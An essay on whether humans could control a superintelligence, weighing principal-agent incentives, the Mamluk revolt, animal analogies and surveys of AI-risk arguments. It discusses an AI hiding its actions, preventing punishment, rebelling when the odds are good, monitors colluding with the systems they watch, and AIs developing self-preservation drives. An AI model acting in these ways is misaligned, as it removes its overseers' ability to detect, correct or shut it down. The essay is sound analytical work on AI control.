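Adults regularly give orders to people who know more than they do. Economists call the person who wants the work done the principal and the person who does it the agent. The agent usually knows more about the work and may want something different, so the principal has to set terms that make it in the agent's interest to work honestly. She can do this without becoming an expert.

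Suppose a baker employs an accountant who understands the books far better than she does. The accountant could gain an amount *g* by stealing. If the chance of discovery is *q* and discovery would cost him *D*, theft is a bad bet when

*g* < *q* × *D*

If a baker's accountant could steal £60,000, and being caught would cost him £600,000 in lost earnings, fines and reputation, a chance of discovery just above 10% would be enough to deter him. An auditor can find the theft for the baker, a court can punish it, and she can hire another accountant.

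These arrangements work less well as the agent becomes more powerful. A superintelligence might gain enormously from taking control, which would make *g* very large. It could be good at hiding its actions, which would make *q* small. If it could prevent people from punishing it, *D* would be close to zero, and even certain discovery would not deter it. Grace likewise says that incentives stop most people with bad intentions from doing anything terrible, but probably work on a narrower range of motives in more capable agents.

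Training from childhood doesn't always solve this problem even with human agents. In the 1240s the sultan of Egypt, al-Salih Ayyub, built an army of Mamluks, boys he bought as slaves and had trained as elite cavalry. When he died in 1249, during a crusade, they kept fighting and helped defeat the invaders. But his son Turanshah began promoting his own followers over them, and in May 1250 they killed him. Mamluks then ruled Egypt until 1517. Their loyalty seems to have been real, but it was to the man who had raised them and didn't pass to his heir. The case is a warning that training for loyalty can fail in this way, though it doesn't predict what an AI would do, since the Mamluks had human ambitions that an AI might lack.

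| Source of influence | Example | What it depends on | Whether a far more capable AI would be subject to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved care | A baby and its mother | A long history of selection | Only if training can produce something similar |
| Law | A patient and a surgeon | Courts that can call on other surgeons, and police who can enforce a verdict | Only while somebody can detect and stop it |
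| Pay | A baker and an accountant | The accountant wants money and can't safely take it | Only if people can offer something it wants and couldn't easily seize |
| Power to dismiss | A board and a chief executive | The executive has to leave when the board tells her to | Only if it can't prevent this, or doesn't want to |

AI companies currently rely mostly on the power to dismiss, and they have more of it than any employer. They can switch off, retrain or delete a system, and it has no legal recourse. Grace adds that employers often prefer people who predictably follow rules to people who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways. If buyers feel the same about AI, companies will have a reason to build systems that stay within narrow roles.

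The law protects a patient under anaesthetic because other people understand surgery as well as the surgeon does. With a superintelligence, the only observers of equal ability might be other AI systems, and Decker wants AI systems to monitor each other. A commenter on his essay objected that the monitors would be less capable than the systems they monitored. The monitors might also cooperate with those systems, as OpenAI's agents cooperated with each other when they were supposed to be working alone. But those agents all had the same goal, and a monitor rewarded for catching cheating would have less reason to cooperate.

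According to Rob Wiblin's summary of their interview, the philosopher Will MacAskill proposes that people pay AI systems for their work and create institutions that let humans make credible contracts with them. He would also train the systems to be very averse to risk.

Aversion to risk could make a modest payment surprisingly effective. Suppose a system can accept one unit of whatever it values, or rebel with a 10% chance of getting 50 units and a 90% chance of getting nothing. On average, rebellion brings in five units. But if the system values an amount *x* at √*x*, the payment is worth 1 to it and rebellion only

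0.1 × √50 ≈ 0.71

so it takes the payment. At a 20% chance of success, rebellion is worth about 1.41 and the system turns the payment down. The offer therefore has to rise as the system becomes more capable, and the system has to believe that people will still pay once they no longer need its work. People would also have to make it averse to risk in the first place, which means relying on training again.

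## How much an argument from animals can prove

Nobody can test the comparison between animals and AI with an experiment, so its value depends on how well arguments by analogy work. Such an argument starts from known similarities between two things and concludes that they probably share something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) includes a good example and a poor one.

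In 1934 the pharmacologist Otto Schaumann was testing synthetic drugs with a chemical structure similar to morphine's. One of them, meperidine, made mice curl their tails into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it would also relieve pain, and tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people confirmed this. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that, like the Earth, the other planets orbit the sun and several have moons. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think they had living creatures too.

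Reid listed more similarities, but Schaumann had the better argument. A drug's structure largely determines what it does in the body, whereas Reid had no reason to think that having a moon causes a planet to have life.

### What Hesse and Bartha require

In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse set three requirements for a good analogy in science. The two things must share observable features. Those features must be causally connected to the outcome that the argument carries over from the old case to the new one. And the new case must not be known to lack something essential to the outcome in the old one. Penicillin, for example, cures infected mice but can kill guinea pigs by upsetting their gut bacteria. Once this is known, the fact that both animals are small rodents is no reason to give a guinea pig penicillin.

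According to the encyclopedia entry, Hesse's first two requirements are too strict. Mathematicians use analogies between things that nobody can observe. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too, though he didn't know what caused the attraction.

Paul Bartha, who wrote the entry, proposes a looser test in his 2010 book *By Parallel Reasoning*. The arguer must say how the shared features are connected to the outcome in the familiar case, and no known difference can break this connection in the new case. The connection can be a cause, a statistical pattern or a mathematical proof. Bartha (2020) agrees with the philosopher John Norton that no universal formula can tell good analogies from bad ones, so people have to know the facts of each case to judge it.

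Gorillas lost out to humans partly because humans wanted their forest, and partly because gorillas bred too slowly to replace their losses and couldn't organise or negotiate. Human intelligence doesn't explain why humans wanted the forest or why gorillas breed slowly. So anyone who argues that humans could end up like gorillas has to show that AI will be cleverer than people, that it would want things people need, and that people could neither stop it nor make a deal with it.

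### Four relationships compared with AI

| | Snail and human | Gorilla and human | Dog and human | Conquered society and conqueror | Human and superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Size of gap** | Immense | Large | Large | No known inborn gap, but often a large one in weapons or organisation | Unknown |
| **Who shaped whom** | Neither chose the other's traits | Neither chose the other's traits | The stronger side bred the weaker | Neither, before they met | The weaker side trains the stronger |
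| **Competition for resources** | Seedlings and damp ground | Forest | Little, since people feed dogs | Land, labour and metals | Possibly land, electricity and computing power, depending on the AI's goals |
| **Weaker side's ability to bargain** | None | None | Slight | Often considerable, through trade, treaties and alliances | Considerable now, uncertain later |
| **Speed of change for the weaker side** | An afternoon, for one flower bed | Decades | Thousands of years | Often years or decades | Unknown, though companies release new models every few months |

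The weaker side didn't make the stronger one in any of the four familiar relationships. Dog breeding seems closest, but the more capable side did the selecting. So neither the success of dog breeders nor the fate of gorillas can show whether people would keep control of a superintelligence.

Whether this difference rules out the analogy depends on Hesse's third requirement. If training can reliably determine what a very capable system will want, the difference is essential and the comparison with gorillas fails. Until we know whether training can do this, the difference weakens the analogy but doesn't refute it.

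The conquered society is the closest match to humans in its ability to bargain, since people can sign contracts, form alliances and withhold their work. But it is a poor match if a superintelligence would be far more intelligent than us. The snail comparison includes that huge gap, but snails can't bargain. A speaker can therefore frighten an audience by talking about snails, or calm it by talking about dogs, without saying anything false. In either case, the speaker would have to explain why the rows that fit matter more than the rows that don't.

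Counting the matching rows wouldn't help. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "is the same colour as", applied to swans, follows the same logic as "is the same length as", applied to lines. If one swan is the same colour as a second, and the second is the same colour as a third, then the first is the same colour as the third, and the same reasoning holds for lines of the same length. Swans of the same colour are often found in groups, but it would be absurd to expect lines of the same length to gather in groups too.

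### One species wins every time

Suppose somebody claims that left-handed people are better at chess and offers as evidence 300 games, all won by the same left-handed champion. The games involve only one left-handed winner. She also has an excellent memory, a good coach and ten hours a day to practise, so we can't tell from the games whether she won because she is left-handed or because of her other advantages.

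Humans are the dominant species in the gorilla, tiger, chicken and snail examples alike. In every case, humans have high intelligence, but they also have language, skilful hands, fire, cumulative culture and the ability to cooperate in groups of millions. Another hundred species that humans control would therefore show more about how far human power extends, but little about which of these advantages it comes from.

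The argument from animals would be stronger with examples in which the dominant species wasn't human. In *Domination*, the lawyer and typographer Matthew Butterick quotes Stuart Russell on the gorilla problem and suggests extending it back through evolution. He says mutations have repeatedly produced species so successful that they came to dominate the species they evolved from, until the next such mutation. If he is right, humans are the latest of many such species.

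Butterick doesn't name any earlier winners, and the evidence from other species is mixed. More than two billion years ago, cyanobacteria, which have no brains, began filling the air with oxygen that was probably poisonous to many other organisms. Early mammals probably had larger brains for their size than most dinosaurs, yet they mostly stayed small for over 100 million years, until an asteroid killed the large dinosaurs. Orcas fit the power claim better. Off South Africa, a few have learned to kill great white sharks for their livers, and other sharks have fled the area.

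Butterick also doubts that a machine would need superior intelligence to dominate people. He says he meets people of superior intelligence all the time in his work and doesn't fear them, but he does fear something that could turn humans into "domesticated animals grazing in its pasture". He therefore prefers to define artificial general intelligence as any synthetic intelligence that can dominate humans. He expects it to be "brutally stupid", perhaps something like an advertising network that has learned to manipulate people on a vast scale.

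Counting any AI that can dominate people as a superintelligence, whatever its intelligence, is a useful warning against watching only for highly intelligent AI. But it drops the gorilla problem's main reason for expecting trouble, which is that the more intelligent species came to dominate. It also means researchers can't use progress in intelligence to judge how close such an AI is.

### What the examples are worth to someone who starts at 10%

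Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a superintelligence would end up deciding what happens to humans. That is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that each example of humans ruling another species is *k* times as likely if the power claim is true as it would be if the claim were false. By Bayes' rule, *n* independent examples change the odds to

(1/9) × *k*^*n*

Nobody has measured *k*, so all the numbers here are illustrative. If *k* is 2 and there are ten independent examples, the odds become

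(1/9) × 2^10 ≈ 114 to 1

which is a probability of about 99%. If the ten examples are really one, the odds become only 2 to 9, or about 18%.

| Illustrative value of *k* | Ten independent examples | Ten examples treated as one |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 41% | 12% |
| 2 | 99% | 18% |
| 5 | More than 99.99% | 36% |

The examples are similar but not identical, so later ones may add a little evidence. If the first doubles the odds and each of the other nine raises them by 5%, the probability comes to about 26%. That would be a good reason to change one's plans, but it is far below 99%.

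The value of *k* depends on what else might explain human power. Someone who thought physical strength decided which species was in charge would have expected gorillas to dominate, so human dominance should surprise them and *k* should be large. But if they think humans got their power from cumulative culture, they would have expected humans to dominate gorillas anyway, so *k* is about 1 and the probability stays at 10% however many animals are on the list.

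Separate arguments about AI can overlap in the same way. A commenter on the forum version of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a list compiled by AI Impacts, objected to asking readers for a number like *k* for each argument, because the arguments aren't independent. For example, the second species argument and the argument about handing decisions to more competent machines both assume that AI will far surpass people. Multiplying the two figures would count that assumption twice.

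### Proof, burden of proof and imagination

Philosophers disagreed about Reid's argument for life on other planets. John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected it because people knew so little about the planets. Susan Stebbing found it "suggestive" because its conclusion was so modest. People disagree about the snail-and-human analogy for similar reasons. Some use it as proof, some to shift the burden of proof, and others to help people imagine what might happen.

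None of the main writers who use the comparison offers it as a strict proof. Nick Bostrom's remark about gorillas comes close, but he supports it with separate arguments about goals and abilities. Dan Hendrycks treats the record of other species as evidence, as does Geoffrey Hinton when he asks audiences for examples. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* does claim certainty, but only because of how it defines intelligence. The analogy would fail as a proof because its examples involve only one dominant species and people still dispute what made it dominant.

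An argument from animals works better as a reason to shift the burden of proof than as a proof in itself. If a new drug kills rats, that doesn't prove it would kill people, but a regulator can reasonably stop the trial until the manufacturer explains why people would be safe. Russell uses gorillas in roughly this way, presenting their situation as a problem that AI researchers have to solve. Joseph Carlsmith and Richard Ngo do too, since neither treats his comparison as conclusive. The encyclopedia entry distinguishes arguments that make a conclusion probable from arguments that make it worth investigating, and these three writers mostly need the second kind.

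A manufacturer can meet the regulator's demand, for example by showing that the drug harms rats through an enzyme that people lack. AI developers should be able to do the same, and Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's argument about training is one attempt. A critic may find their evidence too weak, but a critic who would accept no evidence is treating the analogy as proof. Delay also has drawbacks. Butterick notes that supporters of AI make the same kind of argument in the other direction, claiming that its benefits would be so great that holding it back for any reason is practically immoral.

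Butterick mostly uses gorillas to help people imagine AI. He considers our "failure of imagination" one of the greatest risks, because people prepare for dangers they have met before. He blames films and book covers for making people picture AI as humanoid robots. He imagines asking a gorilla from ten million years ago to describe a future human using only gorilla traits. The gorilla would get a few things right but miss the most important ones. Vincent Conitzer's stories about ants and Noah Smith's remark about sleeping next to a tiger similarly help people imagine AI.

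A vivid comparison can also mislead. In the nineteenth century some physicists thought atoms gave off light much as tuning forks give off sound, so they searched the colours of light from heated gases for the patterns found in musical notes. Quantum mechanics later explained these colours in a completely different way. Someone who pictures humans as snails under a patio may watch for one sudden disaster and give too little attention to a company that gradually lets software make all its decisions.

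### Arguments on a podcast

In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) studied how people argue about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show. They used language models to analyse 463 transcripts with 408 speakers. One model divided the transcripts by topic. Two others separately broke each speaker's argument into a conclusion and its premises, including unstated ones, and another model compared and combined their results.

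The December 2025 version of the study found 1,719 chains of reasoning about AI, of which 82 concerned extinction or a similar catastrophe. Of those 82, 43 were pessimistic, 26 optimistic and 13 neutral. The researchers paired every pessimistic chain with every optimistic one and looked for the earliest point where the two conflicted. Among the pairs that really disagreed, that point was a causal claim in 37%, a forecast in 27% and a moral claim in only about 1%. If the models analyzed the transcripts correctly, the speakers mostly share values and disagree about the kind of causal connection that Hesse asked for.

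A larger version from September 2026 compares 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk with 87 optimistic ones, and groups the arguments by how each speaker expected events to unfold. Several of these arguments are directly relevant to the comparison with animals.

| Argument | Side | Chains | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence with the wrong goals displaces humanity | Pessimistic | 14 | 12 |
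| People can't control something far more intelligent than they are | Pessimistic | 6 | 4 |
| AI minds are too alien for people to understand | Pessimistic | 5 | 4 |
| AI lacks the evolved drives that make humans seek dominance | Optimistic | 6 | 5 |
| A being so much more capable would have no conflict of interest with humans | Optimistic | 1 | 1 |

Of the 35 pessimistic chains of argument about AI's goals and whether people can control it, 6 rest on the intelligence gap. Speakers argued from the machine's goals more than twice as often. So even among pessimists on this podcast, only a minority argue from the difference in power alone, and most also give a reason the machine would act against people.

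The single optimist in the last row draws the opposite conclusion from the same gap, arguing that beings with vastly different abilities care about different things and so have nothing to fight over. A gardener and a snail are a counterexample, because their abilities differ vastly and they both want the lettuces.

Fridman chose whom to interview, and about 88% of these speakers are men, so they aren't typical of the public. The counts show how often speakers used an argument, not whether it changed anybody's mind.

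### What changes people's minds

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an attempt to measure persuasion directly by surveying about 570 Americans in four polls, with 500 people in the main one. Participants estimated how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the likelihood again.

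In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them. The average estimate rose by about 1.3%. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as people building catastrophic tools or technology changing too fast, raised estimates most. The second species argument ranked lower, as did the arguments about competent AI with the wrong goals and about people handing over decisions. An argument from expert opinion ranked last. A reader of the results suggested that this was because it mentioned experts giving a 5% chance of extinction. The average starting estimate was 24%, so people may have lowered theirs toward the experts' figure.

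One of the eleven arguments was a control, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. It ranked third from the bottom at raising estimates but third from the top for how compelling people found it. If AI Impacts divided the 500 people evenly, about 45 read each argument, so a few people's answers could have changed the second species argument's rank. AI Impacts describes the poll as "small and scrappy".

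Adding objections had a larger effect. In the first poll, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. Once AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates tended to rise. So for most readers, the choice of animal may matter less than whether the writer also mentions that humans build AI, whereas gorillas didn't build humans.

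Experts often disagree about whether AI can be compared with animals at all. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with training or experience in AI, whose answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, like other software, and the other saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent, more like a species. Before reading any arguments, 37% agreed that future AIs would be tools without goals or drives of their own, and 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

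The idea of instrumental goals was new or barely familiar to 63% of the experts. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with ideas like this. Learning about these ideas may make people worry, but worried people may also be more likely to read about them. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed answered, and most of the safety researchers among them came from a single fellowship programme.
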